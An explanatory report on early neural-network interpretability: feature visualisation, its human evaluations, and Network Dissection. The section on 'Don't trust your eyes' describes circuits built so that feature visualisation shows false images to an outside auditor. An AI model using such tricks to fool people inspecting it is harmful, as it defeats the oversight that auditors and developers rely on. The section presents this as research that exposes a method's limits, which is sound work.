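# How researchers studied the inside of neural networks before transformer circuit analysis

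## What researchers wanted to know about the inside of a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition. An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out a probability for each of, say, a thousand kinds of object. A language model takes in text and puts out a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers choose the shape of the network and a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs are good. The result often works very well, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and there is no record of what each internal number does.

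Researchers' poor understanding of neural networks became hard to ignore in 2012, when a network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, against 26.1 for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that there was still little insight into how such models worked, and that without it, building a better model came down to trial and error. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) were instead concerned that developers and users kept discovering new capabilities, some of them harmful, in language models long after training. They proposed reverse-engineering the models, as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program without its source code. Most of the methods that later work used to look inside networks date from the years between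 these two papers or close to them.

### Units, weights and layers

The smallest piece worth looking at is a unit, which many papers call a neuron and which computes one number. For example, training might give a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the weights 2 and −1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products to get 2x₁ − x₂. It outputs this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This last step is the rectified linear function, or ReLU.

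activation = max(0, 2·x₁ − 1·x₂)

With inputs 3 and 1 the sum is 5, and 5 is the unit's activation, the value it takes on this input. With inputs 1 and 4 the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. An input with a positive weight excites the unit, and an input with a negative weight inhibits it. (Most units also add a constant, the bias, which changes nothing important here.)

A layer is a set of such units, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input. The ReLU makes depth useful, because without it a chain of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum. It is also a large part of why deep networks are hard to interpret.

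Sometimes researchers need to study several units together instead of one alone. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a weighted combination of the units in one layer a direction. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a unit or direction responds to, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

### Image networks

In a convolutional network, a first-layer unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same unit, with the same weights, at every position. The model that Zeiler and Fergus studied, a typical one, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Its first layer has 96 units, each of which covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels (147 weights, counting the colours) and moves across the image in steps of two pixels. Each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each position. Researchers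 call a unit applied across the whole image this way a channel. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid to 55 by 55 and makes exact position matter less.

Four more convolutional layers follow. Two ordinary layers then take input from all the positions at once, and a final function, softmax, turns each class's score into a probability.

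Channels at different depths respond to different things. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. Most of the later work on vision circuits used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a deeper network of the same general type with 22 layers. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) and entered it in that year's ImageNet contest.

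### Transformers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector for each token (512 numbers in the 2017 model) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then carries a running vector through the network, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, ignoring a normalisation step that rescales it along the way.

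Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, and its units are like the one in the example above. In the 2017 model, it feeds the 512 numbers into 2,048 ReLU units and maps the result back to 512. Only attention layers pass information from one position to another. Each has several attention heads that run in parallel, eight in the 2017 model.

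A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what sort of token to fetch from, the key encodes what sort of token this is, and the value encodes the information to pass on. At the last word of "the cat sat", the head takes the dot product of that word's query with each of the three keys, multiplying matching entries and adding them up. It divides each result by 8, the square root of 64, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and large scores leave softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. Suppose this gives 0 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". Softmax raises *e* to each of these (1, 7.39 and 2.72) and divides by the total, which gives 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. These three numbers are one row of the head's attention pattern. The head mixes the three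 value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at "sat".

For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d_k for the length of a key, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A model that predicts the next token has to block attention to later positions, which it does by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. BERT, the 2018 language model used in most early attention research, does not block them, so its heads can draw on words on either side. In next-token models, a last matrix called the unembedding turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

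Papers often call the entries of an attention pattern "attention weights", but they are activations in the sense used here, because the head computes a new pattern for every sentence, using matrices that stay fixed after training.

### Five questions

"How does this network work?" is too vague to test. Researchers in practice asked narrower things.

| Question | What an answer looks like | Main methods |
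|---|---|---|
| What excites this unit? | Dog faces | Feature visualisation, dataset examples, Network Dissection |
| What information is present here? | A simple classifier can recover sentence length from this layer | Probes |
| Where does the model look? | At "sat", this head takes 67 per cent from "cat" | Attention patterns |
| Which parts matter to the output? | Covering the wheel lowers the probability of the correct class | Occlusion, saliency maps, ablation |
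| How is the output computed? | These units, with these weights, add up to a curve detector | Circuit analysis |

Researchers could easily mistake what a unit responds to for what the classification depends on. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the activity of one channel in the top convolutional layer. They chose the channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. It responded to the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. Someone who looked only at that channel would have concluded that the network recognised the car by its lettering. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the correct class depended on a dog. The classifier combines many channels, and the most active one may have little effect on the result.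 A unit whose outgoing weights were all zero could still respond strongly to some inputs, but it would have no effect on the output.

Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers pushed into the hidden layers. If a probe predicts a property accurately, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

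Asking where a model "looks" is a figure of speech that can mislead. An attention pattern records only the proportions in which a head mixes positions. If the value vector at "cat" is close to zero, an attention weight of 0.67 on that word adds almost nothing to the head's output. Attention patterns are still tempting evidence because they are an actual step of the computation and are easy to plot. As early as 2017, Vaswani and colleagues remarked that individual heads clearly learned different tasks and that many seemed to follow the structure of the sentence.

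Researchers wanted to know which parts of the input or the network matter to the output. For the input, they could cover a piece of the image (occlusion) or use gradients to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel (a saliency map). For the network, they could remove or blank a component (ablation). All of these methods can locate something important without explaining what it does, and circuit analysis aimed to provide that explanation.

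### Three kinds of evidence

The methods also differ in how they support their answers, and the two-input unit from above shows why this matters. Suppose a researcher sees only inputs in which x₁ and x₂ are equal: 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3. The activations are 1, 2 and 3. Since the activation rises by 1 whenever x₂ does, the researcher would naturally conclude that x₂ excites the unit.

Correlating activations with inputs gives the wrong answer here. An intervention reveals the mistake. If we hold x₁ at 3 and raise x₂ from 3 to 4, the activation falls from 3 to 2. Reading the weight on x₂, which is −1, gives the right answer without running the unit.

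Dataset examples (the real inputs that activate a unit most), probes and plots of attention patterns all rely on correlation. They take little compute and use the kind of inputs the network will receive in practice, but coincidences in the data also affect their results.

Researchers can rule out such coincidences by intervening, but what they learn depends on where they intervene. Feature visualisation changes the input until a unit responds strongly. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the resulting image is there because it made the unit fire more. But this link only shows how the image affects the unit. To learn how the unit affects the rest of the network, researchers have to change the unit itself, for instance by setting it to zero, and observe the output.

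Reading the weights is enough to explain the toy unit, but in a real network a weight connects two units, and researchers can interpret it only once they know what both units respond to. An early weight-based method described a unit by the lower-layer units most strongly connected to it. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) listed three problems with this method: nobody knows how many connections to keep, the discarded ones may matter, and the method ignores the nonlinear step between layers.

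Researchers disagree about how much reading the weights can prove on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term "mechanistic" for work that both engages with a model's internals and intervenes to establish cause and effect. Olah and colleagues hold that for a small enough circuit, statements about its behaviour become a matter of mathematical reasoning. They also accept intervention as a test, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. The two positions are closer than they look, because a correct derivation from the weights already implies what any intervention on that circuit would do. But nobody has the full derivation for a large network, and a partial one can leave out an important connection.

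### From 2009 to December 2021

People had looked inside networks before 2009. Barez and colleagues trace the effort back to the 1980s and earlier, and their history supplies the years below for the papers on recurrent networks, probes, labelled units and attention. The main steps were these:

- June 2009: Erhan and colleagues synthesised inputs that excite units in the higher layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images.
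- November 2013: Zeiler and Fergus projected activations back to pixels and ran their occlusion tests. In December, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) followed with synthesised images of whole classes and with saliency maps.
- September 2014: Szegedy and colleagues published InceptionV1.
- 2015: *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) offered a live viewer of activations and cleaner synthesised images. Karpathy and colleagues found units in recurrent text models that tracked quotation marks and brackets. Probing of language representations began around the same time and flourished from 2016 to 2019.
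- 2017: Bau and colleagues matched units to labelled concepts in Network Dissection. The transformer appeared in June, and Olah and colleagues published their article on feature visualisation in the online journal *Distill*.
- 2018 and 2019: BERT appeared, and Clark and colleagues, among others, examined what its attention heads attend to. Jain and Wallace disputed that attention explains a model's output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter answered them.
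- 2020: *Zoom In* set out the circuits programme for vision models in March. The same year a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate states of the residual stream.
- 22 December 2021: Elhage and colleagues published their analysis of transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, in which they identified induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

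## Feature visualisation: synthesising the image that excites a unit

If the dataset images that most excite a unit all show dogs on grass, the unit might respond to dogs, to fur or to grass. Feature visualisation instead builds an image from scratch. A researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that increase the unit's response. If grass doesn't increase the response, it should not appear in the image.

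### The objective, and the ascent step by step

Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on an image x. The task is to find the image that makes a(x) as large as possible, minus a penalty for looking unnatural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem in this way:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\; a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

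R(x) is the penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so researchers use gradient ascent. They run the image forward through the network and record a(x). They then work backwards through the layers to get the derivative of a(x) with respect to every pixel, which tells them whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the activation. They add a small multiple η of the derivative to each pixel, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Without the penalty, the rule is

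$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Feature visualisation uses gradients, as training does, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Erhan and colleagues used this method in 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits them for it.

The two-input unit from the previous section, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose its inputs are the two pixels of an image, and both start at 1, where the activation is 1. The derivative is 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so a step of size 0.1 moves the pixels to 1.2 and 0.9 and raises the activation to 1.5. The derivatives are the same at the new point, so without a penalty the ascent would go on for ever, with the first pixel growing brighter and the second darker. With a penalty of λ = ½ and R(x) = x₁² + x₂², the quantity to maximise is 2x₁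 − x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²), which peaks at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the same values as the unit's weights.

That is the ideal case. A unit deep in a network has many local peaks, and where the ascent ends up depends on where it starts. (Even the toy unit can go wrong. From a start of 1 and 4, the ReLU outputs zero and its derivative is zero too, so the ascent never begins.)

The researcher also has to choose whether to maximise a unit at one position, a whole channel over all positions, or an output class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) maximised channels for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. For classes, they got better images by maximising the score before the softmax than the probability after it. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the rival classes less likely, which does not make the image look more like the target class. They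 acknowledge that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

### Why the plain version gives noise

Without a penalty, gradient ascent on a real image network produces something like television static. The image excites the unit strongly, but it is dominated by high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

Part of the cause seems to be the way these networks shrink an image. A one-dimensional filter that covers three pixels and moves in steps of two has windows over pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, while pixel 4 falls in only one. When derivatives are passed back through the network, pixels 3 and 5 collect them from two windows and tend to change faster than pixel 4. In two dimensions, the result is a checkerboard. Pooling steps create similar patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think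 this is an important part of the explanation, though they say nobody fully understands the cause.

They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and almost all combinations of those numbers look like static. Training adjusts the network only on photographs, so nothing prevents a unit from responding strongly to images that no camera would produce, and an unconstrained search will probably end at one of them.

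### The remedies, from 2009 to 2017

Erhan and colleagues did little to reduce noise beyond holding the overall size of the input fixed, which was enough for small networks trained on handwritten digits. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the method to ImageNet classifiers in 2013, with class scores as the objective and a penalty on squared pixel values, as in the toy example. This penalty keeps pixel values from growing too large, but it penalises fine and coarse patterns equally.

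In 2015, researchers began to target the high frequencies directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blurred the image slightly at every step, in a paper mainly about unrecognisable images that classifiers label with high confidence. Both methods remove real detail along with the noise, because an edge is also a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. In 2016, Tyka got somewhat better results by replacing the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but preserves edges.

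Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka used a different remedy in *Inceptionism*, a 2015 Google blog post. Their program shifted the image by a few random pixels before each step. Static that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid is strengthened by one step and weakened by the next, whereas an eye or a wheel still excites the unit after the shift, so it remains in the image. Later versions also rotate and rescale the image at random.

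The post is better known for DeepDream, which applies the same method to a whole layer instead of one unit. DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in the layer, usually starting from a photograph. The derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so the units that are already most active have the most influence on the next change to the image. This strengthens patterns that the layer responded to only faintly in the photograph, and clouds turn into animals. DeepDream reveals little about any single unit, but the post also included more informative images, synthesised for whole classes. The synthesised dumbbells had a muscular arm attached, presumably because the network had learned the class from photographs of people lifting them.

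In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and searched over those lists instead of over pixels. This gives the most photorealistic results of any of these methods, but it makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. A generator that has only produced dogs with ears will add ears to a dog's face whether or not the unit responds to them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all the remedies on a scale, with generators near the far end. The scale runs from plain gradient ascent, which gives adversarial noise, to a search through real photographs, which brings back the accidental correlations that the method was supposed to remove.

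Their own method stays nearer the other end. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to pixel-fine ripples, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. The program therefore stores the image as a list z of wave coefficients, multiplies each by a factor w that is larger for broad waves, and converts the result to pixels:

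$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

The possible images and the peaks stay the same, but a step of a given size in z now changes broad structure much more than fine detail. The program also decorrelates the colours, because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs. Engineers call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. The researchers could not tell whether the change only speeds up the climb or also leads to different peaks. The images kept improving as the researchers added exponentially more steps, so the ascent had not finished. But the change of coordinates also seemed to reduce fine patterns when they used no other remedy.

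The published method combines this with random changes to the image at each of 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Researchers used this method to publish images for every channel of InceptionV1.

A clean image can still mislead, because a unit may respond to several kinds of input and the ascent finds only one. One InceptionV1 channel gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. To check, they optimised several images together and added a diversity term that rewards them for being different. For each image, they took every pair of channels i and j in a layer, multiplied their activations at each position and added up the products:

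$$G_{ij}=\sum_{\text{positions}} a_i\,a_j$$

The more alike these tables are for two images, the lower the diversity term. The sum ignores position, so moving the same dog's head does not make two images count as different. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur. Because the term pushes images to differ, it can introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. It also revealed channels with no single subject, including one for cats, foxes and cars.

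### From single units to a map of a layer

The next two articles from the same circle tried to use the synthesised images as a kind of dictionary for the channels. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues examined what a layer computed at each position in a photograph. The output at each position is a list of several hundred activations, which means nothing to a reader, so they replaced the numbers with the synthesised images of the most active channels. They also added attribution, an estimate of how much each channel raised or lowered the score of a class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a reader could then find a floppy-ear channel active at the dog's ear and see that it counted towards a dog breed.

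Carter, Armstrong and colleagues used a million images instead of a single photograph in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They ran the images through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each. An algorithm then placed these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and synthesised an image for each averaged direction. The resulting atlas shows combinations of channels that occur in practice, which a catalogue of single channels cannot show. It also suggested a mistake the network might make. The region that supported "great white shark" contained something like the stitching on a baseball, and when the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the image a great white shark.

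That test worked because the researchers used the synthesised image only to form a guess, then checked the guess on a photograph. Such a map has its own distortions, because averaging can blend unlike activations and two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between lists of hundreds of numbers.

### Do the images help people predict a unit?

Until 2020, the case for feature visualisation rested largely on how convincing the images looked. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the images helped people predict what excites a channel. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and nine that excited it least, then picked which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the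 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet.

With synthetic references, ten participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly in 92 ± 2 per cent. (The margins are two standard errors.) They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. With no references, they performed close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap in the same set-up, with 72 ± 4 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 ± 3 per cent for photographs. When people saw only one strongly exciting image, as they often would in a published article, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs.

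In the same study, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Channels that the researchers had picked because they looked interpretable gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so the attractive examples in publications may be fairly representative in this respect.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a fair reply for prediction, but the experiment could not test the claim made for synthetic images, which is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If dogs nearly always appear with grass, reference photographs full of grass will help a participant choose a new photograph with grass in it, even if the unit ignores grass. A participant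 could therefore score 92 per cent and still be wrong about what excites the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads will choose the copy in which the dog's head is visible. The researchers tested 18 units, with 50 online participants in each of five conditions, and also did every trial themselves. This gave 7,350 trials in all.

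| Reference images | Correct answers, online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic: nine diverse feature visualisations | 67 ± 4% (68% in the abstract) |
| Natural: nine photographs that excite the unit strongly | between 66 and 67% |
| Mixed: five such photographs and four synthetic images | between 66 and 67% |
| Blurred: the photographs, with all but the most exciting patch blurred | between 66 and 67% |

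Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Simple rules did nearly as well as the images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was visible gave 63 per cent accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch.

The test was hard even for the two researchers who had designed it, who scored only 1 to 6 per cent higher than the online participants. In some photographs the two squares made little difference to the activation, and accuracy tended to rise with that difference. The squares also had a fixed size, so they could not cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy differed by only about seven points between no help and the best help, so it was hard to distinguish good references from very good ones. The synthetic images were no longer clearly worse than photographs, as they had been in the earlier study, but they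 did not beat them, as they should have on this test if they isolated causes as well as their supporters had hoped.

### Networks built to mislead

Human viewers might perform poorly because they misread the images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the images themselves can be wrong, and began by building networks for which feature visualisation produces wrong images.

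Their fooling circuit relies on the fact that an image in the middle of gradient ascent never looks like a photograph. It begins as noise and ends as something visibly synthetic. They trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, which it got right 99.49 per cent of the time. They then took two existing units of InceptionV1, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts, and wired up three more. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to this:

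B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = max(0, B + C)

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large constant pushes B to zero, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero, B equals D, and gradient ascent on A produces an image of a donut. Anyone who inspected A this way would take it for a donut detector, though it doesn't respond to donuts in photographs, except in the few that E misclassifies. Repeating the circuit for every unit in the last layer swapped the visualisations across the whole layer, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Setting a unit's weights by hand made its visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

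A second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. In a layer of ResNet-50, a later and deeper image network, Geirhos and colleagues added extra units with a bias so negative that they stay at zero for every natural image. These units switch on only at the extreme activations reached during feature visualisation, where they determine the synthesised image. Feature visualisation then produced nearly the same image for all 512 units in the layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

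The obvious use for such a trick is to deceive an outside auditor, such as a regulator who inspects a company's model with feature visualisation. It works only if the deceiver controls the network and the auditor uses a predictable method. Geirhos and colleagues say that this may rarely be plausible, and they offer the two constructions mainly to prove that a unit's synthetic image can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

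They then looked for a milder version of the same problem in an ordinary InceptionV1. If a synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer and rescaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Compared with photographs of their own class, the synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

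Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes a little further than their result supports. Photographs of one class share backgrounds as well as objects. An image that isolated the cause of a response would leave out the backgrounds, and this would lower its score without making it a worse explanation. The missing backgrounds may not explain a score near zero in layers that respond to parts of objects, however. The result also covers only one method and the class units in the last layer, which the researchers chose because it is already known what those units are supposed to detect.

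### What a maximum can guarantee

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* proves a limit on how well feature visualisation can predict a unit's activation. It treats a unit as a function f from images to a number between 0 and 1, and assumes the viewer has a perfect feature visualisation, consisting of the images with the highest and lowest activations and both values. The viewer must then predict f(x) for any other image x. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit and every way of predicting from the visualisation, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

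For example, the toy unit without its ReLU computes 2x₁ − x₂. If each pixel runs from 0 to 1, this function has its highest value, 2, at the image (1, 0) and its lowest, −1, at (0, 1). The function x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 has the same highest and lowest values at the same two images. But at (0, 0) the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint, 0.5. A viewer who knows both extreme images and their values therefore cannot tell whether (0, 0) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

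Geirhos and colleagues show that the guarantee fails even if the viewer knows that f is a trained neural network, that it is piecewise linear, or that it only rises as its inputs rise. The guarantee holds for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If the viewer knows a tight limit on how fast f can change from one image to the next, they can at least use the extremes to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

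The theorem concerns the worst unit in each family, and an error on any image counts, including static. It also assumes that the viewer sees only the two extremes, with no set of diverse images and no photographs. A method can fail this test and still be right about most units on most photographs, so the theorem is consistent with Borowski's experiments, in which participants did much better than chance with the same kind of images. The proof rules out using a visualisation as a guarantee of how a unit behaves, for instance in an audit, but only experiments can show how often visualisations mislead in ordinary research.

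### The reply: other evidence

The method's developers never claimed that it was sufficient. *Feature Visualization* concludes that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and calls it a building block to be used with other tools. Later circuit research followed this advice. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 relies on seven separate arguments, only one of which uses synthesised images.

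The reply works well against the fooling circuit, because a researcher who also looked at photographs would see feathers among the dataset examples for unit A but a donut in its synthetic image, and would know something was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods. They add that an adversary can manipulate dataset examples too, so checking both kinds of image may not be enough.

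This defence works less well against the human experiments. In Zimmermann's mixed condition, people saw photographs and synthetic images together and did no better than with either kind alone. A synthetic image that agrees with the photographs seems to add little to a viewer's ability to predict the unit. If it disagrees, the viewer needs a third kind of evidence to decide between them, which can come from reading the weights or editing the network. On this view the synthetic image is an easy source of hypotheses, a more modest role than many readers gave it in 2017.

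### Newer networks, and work since 2023

The 2017 recipe was developed on InceptionV1 and works less well on deeper networks. Fel and colleagues found that on a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the recipe produced images with far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, however many random transformations they added. Their alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave that makes up the image at the average for ImageNet photographs. The ascent can then change only the phase, which determines where the crests of each wave fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so fixing the strengths should lose little of importance.

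Fel and colleagues ran a version of the covered-square test with 174 participants, using the output units of three networks. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than people who saw images from the 2017 recipe, whose results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no images. Vision transformers were the hardest of the three networks to predict. Fel and colleagues also concede that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on a statistical quirk, an accurate picture of it may have to look unnatural.

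*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activation patterns of real photographs instead of maximising activation. It takes photographs that belong to a class or excite a unit, records how each channel's activations are distributed in several layers, and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have the same distribution. This removes the repeated eyes and stripes that maximisation tends to produce, because real photographs don't repeat features so often. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit, so that the image for a beak unit doesn't include grass just because birds often stand on it.

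The images are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues gave the images for ImageNet classes to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, and counted how often its first choice was the right class:

| Images | Made from ResNet-50 | Made from a large vision transformer (ViT-L-32) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.8% |

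In a study with 58 people, VITAL also did best when participants described an image in their own words. It still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

These scores measure whether an image looks like its class, so VITAL scores well partly because it copies the statistics of photographs of that class. This makes the method much closer to using dataset examples, with their risk of accidental correlations, which the weighting step then has to remove. Geirhos's layer-by-layer comparison would not be decisive either, because a method that matches activations in the intermediate layers should pass it almost by design. A covered-square experiment would be more informative because it tests what causes a response.

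The choice of constraint was still unsettled in 2026. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made penalties may introduce biases from outside the network. It also criticises newer methods that use text prompts to steer a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, because converting an image into a prompt loses information. It proposes an alternative, EnergyDPS.

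*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the method produced face-like images. But across several runs, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the cleanest face came from a run with lower activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This is sensible for illustrating a known result, but when nobody yet understands a unit, researchers can end up choosing the images that match their expectations.

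Researchers have also applied the method to directions instead of single units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images for directions that represent labelled concepts such as "boat", using the 2017 random transformations to reduce noise. *SALVE* (2025) does the same for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time.

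Other researchers have gone back to photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a survey in which people labelled about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features in vision transformers. For each feature, the annotators saw the photographs that activated it most, the patch responsible and the class. Many early-layer features looked meaningless on the whole photograph but became consistently interpretable once the annotators could see which patch had activated them.

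## Network Dissection and the sentiment neuron: do single units carry nameable concepts?

Someone still has to look at a synthesised image and decide what it shows, and two people may disagree. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgement with a score. The method compares where a channel is active with where people have marked a dog, a wheel or the colour red. It then names the channel after the concept that fits best.

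### How the score works

The comparison needs images with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image, while most others cover only the pixels where the concept appears. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

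The researchers then take the channels one at a time:

1. They run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. They set a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the whole image set.
3. They enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold, M.
4. For each concept c, they compare M with the labelled region L_c. They divide the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the images:

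$$\text{IoU}_{c}=\frac{\sum |M\cap L_c|}{\sum |M\cup L_c|}$$

5. They give the channel the name of the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if that score (the "intersection over union") is above 0.04.

Suppose a channel's marked regions contain 1,000 pixels, the "dog" labels contain 3,000, and 500 pixels are in both. Together they cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 500 = 3,500 pixels, so the score is 500/3,500, or about 0.14, and the channel counts as a dog detector.

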